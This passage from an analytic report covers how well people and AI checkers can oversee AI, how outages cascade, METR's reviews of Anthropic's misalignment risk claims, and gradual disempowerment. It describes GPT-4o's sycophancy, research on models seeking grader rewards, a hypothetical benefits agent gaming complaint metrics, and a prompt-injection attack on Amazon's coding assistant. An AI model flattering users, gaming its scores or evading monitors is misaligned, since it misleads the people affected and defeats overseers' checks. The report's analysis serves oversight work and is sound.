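The agency could also review fewer cases more carefully. At five minutes a case, the 20 officials can read 1,920 files a day, just under a tenth of the total. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions for people: "in the loop", where they approve each decision, "on the loop", where they monitor the system and step in on exceptions, and "over the loop", where they set its goals and review overall results.

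If 2% of the decisions are wrong, a random sample of that size will contain about 38 of the day's 400 errors, and the review won't help the other 362 people. But if the error rate doubles, the officials will find about 77 errors, so the agency will probably know within a day that something has changed. Random checks are therefore a good way to detect a faulty system, but they don't reliably protect each person from its errors.

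Officials could instead read the 1,920 cases in which the software is least certain. If half of the errors are among them, the officials will see 200. But they will miss the errors the software makes with high confidence, so the agency still needs some random checks.

### Do people catch the errors they see?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a recent experiment in which 2,784 people received suggestions for labelling data, and some of the suggestions were wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude towards AI also corrected fewer. The effect of effort matters for office software, where an employee can often accept a suggestion with one click but has to write an explanation to reject it.

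*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public did identification tasks with advice from an AI system. On easy items where the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. Beliefs about AI made no detectable difference in this experiment. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so training may not explain the gap.

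Medical experts sometimes abandon a right answer because of an AI system's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then could revise their estimates after seeing an AI system's. In 67 of 560 assessments, the AI's advice led them to change their minds about whether the figure was above 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned right answers, but it made the resulting errors larger.

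That 7% understates the risk from bad advice, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The figures for cadets and the public count only cases where the advice was wrong, so the experts were not necessarily more careful than the cadets.

Doing more research does not always help a reviewer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested people who knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. In one of its two studies, participants became more confident in the system's answers after looking for information online, even when the answers were wrong.

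People can also pay too little attention to software, and someone who ignores every recommendation is not overseeing the tool any more than someone who accepts them all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool but gradually returned to their old habits.

### Can a rule requiring review make things worse?

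In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the required checking. Green argued that the policies can also do harm. The promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt software it could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who signed the decision, even if that official had 29 seconds to read the file.

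Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. The public could then review the plan before agencies could use the algorithm.

The evidence that people can't check software is weaker for experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had little reason to care whether their answers, such as predictions about reoffending, were right. Three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker effects. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on tasks from their own field.

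Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. The staff had spoken to the callers and could look up the families' records, so they did not depend on the score alone.

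*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. As models improve, people may therefore add less by checking each answer, unless they have information that the model lacks. The Texas physicians who reversed many of the initial refusals in Medicare's pilot may have had such information.

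Reviewers also need practice at finding errors, which is hard to get when errors are rare. Many airports give screeners this practice by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags, then telling them whether they spotted the fake. A benefits agency could do the same with old cases that officials are known to have decided wrongly.

We think Green is right about rules that only require a person to be present. In the studies where review worked, the reviewers were experts who had their own information, enough time and the power to disagree. An agency that can't provide those conditions should not count its reviewers as a safeguard.

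### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Developers must also make overseers aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

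This covers all four steps, but the Act sets no minimum time per case and does not require anyone to test how many errors the overseers catch. An office that gives its reviewers 29 seconds could argue that it complies, and a court would have to decide whether such oversight is "effective".

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026 for systems in fields such as hiring, education and credit. Euronews (2025) gives the examples of software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the rules that the European Commission proposed to delay. The Parliament approved an amended version of the proposal in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single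 reading* (2026). The stated reason for the delay was to have the necessary technical standards and support ready first.

The changes are now in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new application date for these systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives August 2, 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products.

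Until then, people in the EU can rely on older data protection law. It restricts important decisions made entirely by software and, where it allows them, often gives people a right to human intervention. In the United States, the rules vary by state and field. Since 2025, for example, California has required insurers to have a doctor or another qualified professional make decisions to refuse care as medically unnecessary. That would rule out refusals by software alone, but a doctor could still sign a refusal very quickly.

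The high-risk list in European law mostly covers decisions about people, along with credit scoring and some safety systems on power grids. It leaves out most social media feeds, shopping agents and coding agents. The law will therefore require the most human oversight where officials already keep files and hear appeals, and much less where nobody sees more than a small part of what the AI does.

### When AI checks AI

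After finding the missed incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed almost 400 working years to read them all.

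AI review is often the only practical way to check so much material, but it works less well when the checker has the same blind spots as the system it checks. Goel and colleagues measure how alike two models' mistakes are:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of the questions. If they agree on 91% instead, that is 9 percentage points more than expected, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than models with unrelated errors would, and a score of 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is and whether two wrong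 answers are the same.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to difficult questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

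AI judges may give higher marks to models similar to themselves partly because better models are both more accurate and more similar to a good judge. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. These models are all old now, so current judges may show a weaker or stronger preference.

A good checker can be much less useful if it shares blind spots with the system it checks. Suppose a coding agent makes 500 mistakes, and a second model catches 90% of the mistakes it is able to recognize. If it can recognize them all, it misses only 50. If half of them come from a blind spot that both models share, it catches 225 and misses 275. A checker that caught only 60% of mistakes but shared no blind spots with the agent would do better, catching 300.

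Using another company's model to check an AI system's work may not be enough, because Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share errors. Organizations can add checks of a different kind, such as fixed rules, software tests or a person who looks at the original documents. They should also test the checker on mistakes it missed before, because mistakes invented for the test may be the kind it already catches.

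### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

Outside experts can also oversee the companies that build AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses risks including catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers, users or the public intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The company argues, in part, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its monitoring would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

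METR's reviewers agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

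The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

METR had reached a similar verdict on a different risk in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence from other sources, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

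By November, METR was less reassured about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much more access this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them.

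The October finding is only temporary reassurance. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, it will rise as they become more capable, unless Anthropic's safeguards and its methods for detecting misalignment improve as well.

### Ranking the six functions

The ranking below starts with the function that people can least oversee. We judged how well people could carry out the four steps with reasonable effort, which is often more than they do now.

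| Rank | Function | The main obstacle | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hardest to oversee) | Information routing | Noticing: each person sees a different feed, and nobody sees what an agent hides | Published code and experiments |
| 2 | Upkeep | Understanding: agents write more than people can read | Tests, and the ability to restore an earlier version |
| 3 | Coordination | Judging: prices can be too high even if no one agreed to raise them | Records of prices and purchases |
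| 4 | Resource allocation | Intervening: payments and trades are too fast for people | Limits set in advance, trading halts and quick feedback on losses |
| 5 | Decision | Judging: reviewers have little time and may trust the software too much | Case files, appeals and people with a reason to object |
| 6 (easiest to oversee) | Memory | Noticing: few people check an answer that sounds right | Original documents, which readers can compare with the answer |

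Information routing ranks ahead of upkeep because it often has no right answer to test against. No test can establish which ten posts a person should see, for example, whereas a programmer can test code that nobody has read. Upkeep could take first place if agents start to write most of the tests as well as the code, since the same misunderstanding could then appear in both.

Resource allocation and decision was the hardest function to rank. A bank soon learns whether a borrower has stopped paying, but an asylum office may never learn that it sent someone back to danger. Still, people can stop most decisions about individuals before they take effect or reverse them on appeal, and the person affected usually knows that a decision was made. Military targeting is the clearest exception, and would come near the top if it were ranked separately.

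## Where would a failure or a misaligned objective spread?

A mistake that nobody stops in time can disrupt systems that were working well. The size of such a cascade depends mostly on how many others each failure causes.

### A simple model of a cascade

Call that average number R. One failure causes R others, each of those causes R more, and so on, so the expected total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + …

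If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the sum is 1/(1 − R).

| R | Expected failures, including the original one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the cascade can continue until somebody cuts the connections or nothing is left to fail.

Suppose five other systems depend on each system, and each of the five has a fallback that works 90% of the time. R is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so one failure leads to an expected total of two, including the first. If companies neglect the fallbacks until they work only 82% of the time, R rises to 0.9 and the expected total to ten. Concentration can have the same effect. With nine dependent systems instead of five, R would be 0.9 even if the fallbacks still worked 90% of the time.

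R also rises when systems run too close to full capacity to take over one another's work, and when faults spread faster than people can disconnect the affected equipment.

A record of small outages is weak evidence that R is low. In the example with neglected fallbacks, all five fallbacks work in 37% of failures, and those failures spread no further. A few very large cascades bring the average up to ten, and a company might run for years before it had one.

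### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a fund manager had begun to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. The manager's program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

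High-speed trading firms bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume without bringing in buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. For example, if volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program set to sell 9% of the volume would raise its sales from 900 contracts a minute to 4,500. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

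The fall spread to ordinary shares, partly because some firms traded in both markets. Many automated traders then stopped trading, which left so few offers to buy that some shares briefly sold for a cent.

An automatic safeguard ended the slide by pausing trade in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and by about 3 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier prices. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The regulators' emphasis on one large seller remains disputed. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, saying his fake orders had contributed to the crash.

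### The CrowdStrike failure of 2024

Such a short pause would not have helped in July 2024, when CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update relied on 21 inputs, but the company's security program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, it tried to access memory it was not allowed to use, and Windows crashed.

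CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download a fix. Staff had to go to these machines and delete a file by hand. Some organizations kept the keys to their encrypted disks on computers that had also crashed. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its software for assigning crews could not catch up, while other US airlines recovered sooner.

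One faulty CrowdStrike update directly crashed millions of computers, and most of those computers caused few other failures, so a single average R describes the crash badly. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company later introduced staged releases for such updates.

### What happened in November 2026

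A series of outages in November 2026 made many people suspect a common cause. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) collects the reported explanations for nine of the outages.

| Date | Service | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft 365, including Outlook email | A hidden Windows defect, exposed by heavy traffic |
| November 13 | US air traffic control | A flood of messages after a router installation |
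| November 13 | Workday's business software | Programs at a backup site changed the live databases |
| November 13 | Anthropic's Claude | No public explanation |
| November 16 | United Airlines | An unspecified technical problem |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in the bank's own systems |
| November 17 | The US National Security Agency (NSA) | A software patch for security flaws |
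| November 17 | Apple services, including iCloud | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott's website and app | No public explanation |

Hochstein found no reports of cyberattacks in these nine cases. Mir also mentions outages at courts and links to a news report about a cybersecurity threat to courts in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the courts' problems may have been different.

The air traffic failure was the most disruptive. About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds destabilized old equipment at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traced the attempts to sites in Arkansas and Texas, and the network stabilized once the contractor, L3Harris, blocked both. The government stopped departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m., and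 traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though the FAA does not attribute all of these directly to the stop.

The people involved disagree about who was at fault, but none of their explanations involves AI. The Associated Press's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that FAA head Bryan Bedford blamed a technician who forced through an installation on a flawed fibre-optic line. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, and the router's maker says the device worked as the installer had configured it.

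Backup equipment helped cause or spread some of the outages. Bedford said the flood of messages began on a backup copper line, and Workday's problem started at a disaster recovery site. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. As servers stopped responding, the service automatically redistributed traffic. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a company executive called the result a "cascading failure".

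When an AI provider fails, its customers can overload the providers they switch to. The same can happen when traffic from failed servers moves to those still working. If ten servers each run at 80% of capacity and two fail, the other eight have to run at 100%. If another fails, the remaining seven would need to run at about 114%, which they can't do.

### Did AI cause any of these outages?

There is no good evidence that AI attacked or mismanaged any of these systems. The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) reported on November 18 that nothing indicated AI had been involved, and that federal officials and experts thought the outages were unrelated. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, caused confusion by repeating an unnamed colleague's belief that AI was responsible.

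AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA and bank outages, by finding so many security flaws that organizations had to patch their software in a hurry. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner's office blamed the outages on botched patches for flaws that AI had helped find. On November 24, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reported that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, had also attributed recent glitches to urgent AI-related security patching.

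Hochstein found explicit reports of security patching only in the NSA's case. JPMorgan's explanation doesn't rule out patching, because a patch could have introduced the bug. We think an indirect role for AI is well supported for the NSA and plausible for the banks, but unsupported for the other outages.

Patching could produce a cluster of outages even if none of them caused another. Suppose an organization installs 100 patches a month and one in 200 breaks something. It will have one failure every two months. If AI discoveries raise the number of patches to 1,000 a month, it will have five failures a month. If R is 0.5, the expected total rises from one failure a month to ten, even though no system has become more dependent on any other.

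Faster patching may still be worth the outages it causes. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that it resembles closing a bridge to repair a crack, and he hopes the number of fixes will peak and then fall. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help its 3,000 staff patch flaws that one Anthropic model exposed. If such teams clear the backlog, patching should cause fewer outages.

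### How the six functions depend on one another

The table shows our estimates of how soon a serious failure of one function would disrupt the others, whether or not AI caused it. Each row starts with the function that fails.

| Failing function | Memory | Information routing | Decision | Coordination | Resource allocation | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | n/a | Hours | Days | Days | Days | Days |
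| Information routing | Weeks | n/a | Days | Hours | Hours | Days |
| Decision | Weeks | Little effect | n/a | Days | Days | Little effect |
| Coordination | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | n/a | Days | Days |
| Resource allocation | Hours | Hours | Hours | Hours | n/a | Hours |
| Upkeep | Hours | Hours | Hours | Hours | Hours | n/a |

The table's entry for upkeep is based on a faulty update, because most software would keep running for weeks if programmers and their agents simply stopped work. Its entry for resource allocation is based on a long power cut or a widespread failure of payments.

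False information can disrupt financial markets within minutes. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. US shares lost about $136 billion in value, then recovered almost at once when the agency denied the story. A rumour about a bank could do more lasting damage, because customers who have withdrawn their savings may not bring them back.

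An attack on a coding assistant could reach all six functions. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* describes an attacker who put malicious instructions into Amazon's coding assistant in July 2025. People had installed the affected product 964,000 times. Only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running, so a more careful attacker might have done serious harm.

Two functions can also block each other's recovery. Power companies need working software to run their control rooms, and programmers need electricity to repair that software. CrowdStrike's customers had a small version of this problem when the keys they needed to recover their computers were on machines that had also crashed.

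### Power, water and telecoms

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that AI and critical infrastructure increasingly depend on each other. Utilities and telecom companies use AI to help run their networks, and the data centres that run AI need electricity, water and communication lines. If AI gradually replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in during a crisis.

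Pendleton and colleagues compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to attacks they still struggle with. They want companies and governments to add protections now, because removing AI or redesigning systems around it will become more expensive. Their warning applies more to future power grids than to today's, where AI mostly makes forecasts and gives advice.

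Power cuts already threaten AI services more than AI failures threaten the power supply. ARI points out that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, and that an attack on the large transformers serving a site could close it for months. Fibre-optic cables often run beside power lines, so one storm or construction accident can cut both, leaving a data centre unable to serve its users even if its generator works.

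Data centres can also disturb the grid. When a fault occurs, their protective equipment may switch them all to backup power at once. This happened in northern Virginia in July 2024, when a power line fault led about 60 data centres to drop some 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Operators had to reduce generation to match. They avoided a blackout, but a larger group of data centres could be harder to manage.

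### Should AI count as critical infrastructure?

ARI, a US advocacy group, wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The sector would include model developers, AI data centres, specialized chipmakers and the companies that deliver AI services. ARI uses four tests from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency:

- The organizations form a coherent sector with common functions.
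- Disrupting them would seriously harm security, the economy, or public health or safety.
- Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage the sector's risks.
- Better coordination between government and companies would help.

We think AI passes the last test most easily. After Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed in September, customers could not tell whether the services shared a supplier. A government agency could ask for that information in confidence. AI's case is weaker on the first test because a chip factory, a chatbot company and a data centre have very different weaknesses, and many such businesses already belong to the designated information technology sector.

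Designation alone would also not prevent failures. Air traffic control, banking and information technology were all designated sectors in November 2026. ARI accepts that more is necessary and asks Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security standards. Those standards could require staged updates and tests of backup systems, which would affect R more than designation would.

### When nothing stops working

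Unlike an outage, misalignment can spread without interrupting service. If a chatbot subtly favours the wrong goal, every copy of it will do the same. The copies can still answer every question on time, so status pages show no errors and customers have no reason to switch to a fallback.

Suppose a million people a day ask a chatbot whether to leave their jobs, and good advice would encourage half of them to leave. If the chatbot encourages 55%, it wrongly encourages 50,000 people a day. Each answer may sound reasonable, and no user sees enough answers to notice the pattern. Even a tester who knew the right share was 50% would need to check about 800 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Friends also give bad advice, but some wrongly encourage people to leave and others wrongly discourage them, so their mistakes partly cancel out.

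Developers have already released a model with a shared bias of this kind. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT at the time, and it became sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged some people's anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. This probably weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check.

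OpenAI's usual tests had not caught the model's sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the people who tried the model in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Users soon posted absurd examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. A milder change might have lasted for months, because users would have had nothing striking to post.

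Switching to a rival might not have helped. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in the study also rated sycophantic answers more highly and trusted them more. A company that relied on customer ratings might therefore mistake sycophancy for an improvement.

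Newer research concerns models that learn to seek high scores from whatever grades their work. Many developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour while its users or developers favoured another. Later versions more often chose the behaviour the grader favoured.

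The experiment used versions without safety training and gave them artificial beliefs, so it does not show how often a public product behaves this way, but it does suggest that the tendency can grow during training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a possible reason. Its mathematical framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work on many kinds of task, such as seeking a high score.

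An office that used a model with a misaligned objective might see only good results. Suppose a benefits office scores an AI agent by how many cases it closes without a complaint. The agent could learn to write refusals that discourage people from complaining. The office's figures would improve while more people lost money they were owed. The office would miss the problem if it monitored the agent with the same figures, so it would need to check some cases against the original files.

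### Could people lose control gradually?

Each AI system could also do exactly what its owner wants while people as a whole lose influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument in six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems can't function without human work and thought.
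3. If AI replaces much of that work and thought, people will lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one can weaken it in the others.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people could become unable to direct events or obtain resources, perhaps even the food they need.

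Harm can spread from the economy to politics without any AI system disobeying anyone. A government that gets most of its taxes from people's wages has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and willing to work. That reason weakens if most of its taxes later come from AI companies' profits. The companies can use the same profits to influence elections and news, which makes it harder for voters to change the tax system.

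Kulveit and colleagues think competition would drive the shift of decisions from people to AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose customers to a faster, cheaper rival that doesn't. People might even become richer while their share of decisions shrinks, so living standards would be a poor warning sign.

Oil-rich states offer a rough test of the claim that governments serve people partly because they need them. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and did not find that oil made them less democratic. Norway also stayed democratic after it found oil, perhaps because its institutions were already strong. The evidence is mixed. Oil states also still need people to serve as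 police and soldiers, while a government with capable enough AI might not.

### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect a much less dramatic outcome. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its main economic effects to take decades because, even after a capable model is invented, firms have to build useful products, reorganize work and satisfy regulators. They also expect more and more people to have jobs directing and checking AI. Companies will have a reason to keep people in charge, because a company that can't control its AI will have accidents and lose money.

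This directly challenges the third of Kulveit and colleagues' claims, since people who control AI still have influence. The slow timetable matters less, because people could still lose influence over fifty years, though they would have more time to respond.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by writers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that people were already taking up AI much faster than earlier technologies. Many employees use it without waiting for their institutions to reorganize. The reply also questions whether people would keep the job of controlling AI if AI became better at that too.

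Members of both camps later published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems. They disagreed mainly about how soon much more capable AI would arrive and how quickly it would change society.

The six functions support different sides of the argument. Grid operators have used machine learning since the 1990s without letting it run the grid, and few asset managers give AI control of trades. Both facts fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view well, but software development fits it badly. At the company that doubled its code output, the share of changes that human reviewers commented on became much smaller within about a year.

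We think gradual disempowerment is a serious possibility but far from certain. The argument depends most on whether organizations that keep people in control will lose to those that don't. Laws can prevent this. For example, if every bank must have a person who can explain and reverse a refusal, no bank gains by dropping that person. Such laws would be harder to pass if the companies they restrict had already gained much of the political influence, which is why the link between the systems matters so much to the argument.

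### Ranking the six functions

The ranking below starts with the function whose failure would spread furthest into the others. It accounts for how much of each function AI now performs, so it also reflects where an AI failure could start.

| Rank | Function | How a failure would spread | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (spreads furthest) | Upkeep | A faulty update or shared flaw reaches the software behind every function | Staged updates and saved earlier versions |
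| 2 | Resource allocation | Failed payments stop purchases and wages, and a power cut stops most other work | Trading halts, power reserves and fixed controls |
| 3 | Information routing | False or slanted information affects markets, officials and voters | News sources that people can reach directly |
| 4 | Memory | Errors pass into answers, case files and later models | Original documents and corrections |
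| 5 | Coordination | Late deliveries and bad deals affect trading partners | Spare stock and other markets |
| 6 (spreads least) | Decision | Most errors harm the person concerned and their family | Appeals and separate decision-makers |

We rank upkeep above resource allocation because AI already writes and changes a great deal of software but does not control most power grids. If we ignored AI's role, resource allocation would come first, because a long power cut disrupts almost everything. Decision comes last because a wrongful refusal rarely stops another function, even when it ruins someone's life. Military targeting is again an exception, because a mistaken strike could start a war.

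Information routing would rank first if we considered only misaligned objectives. A faulty update usually makes something crash, so programmers know where to look. But a feed or chatbot that slightly favours one side can influence the voters, judges and regulators who would have to correct it, and they may never learn that they were influenced.
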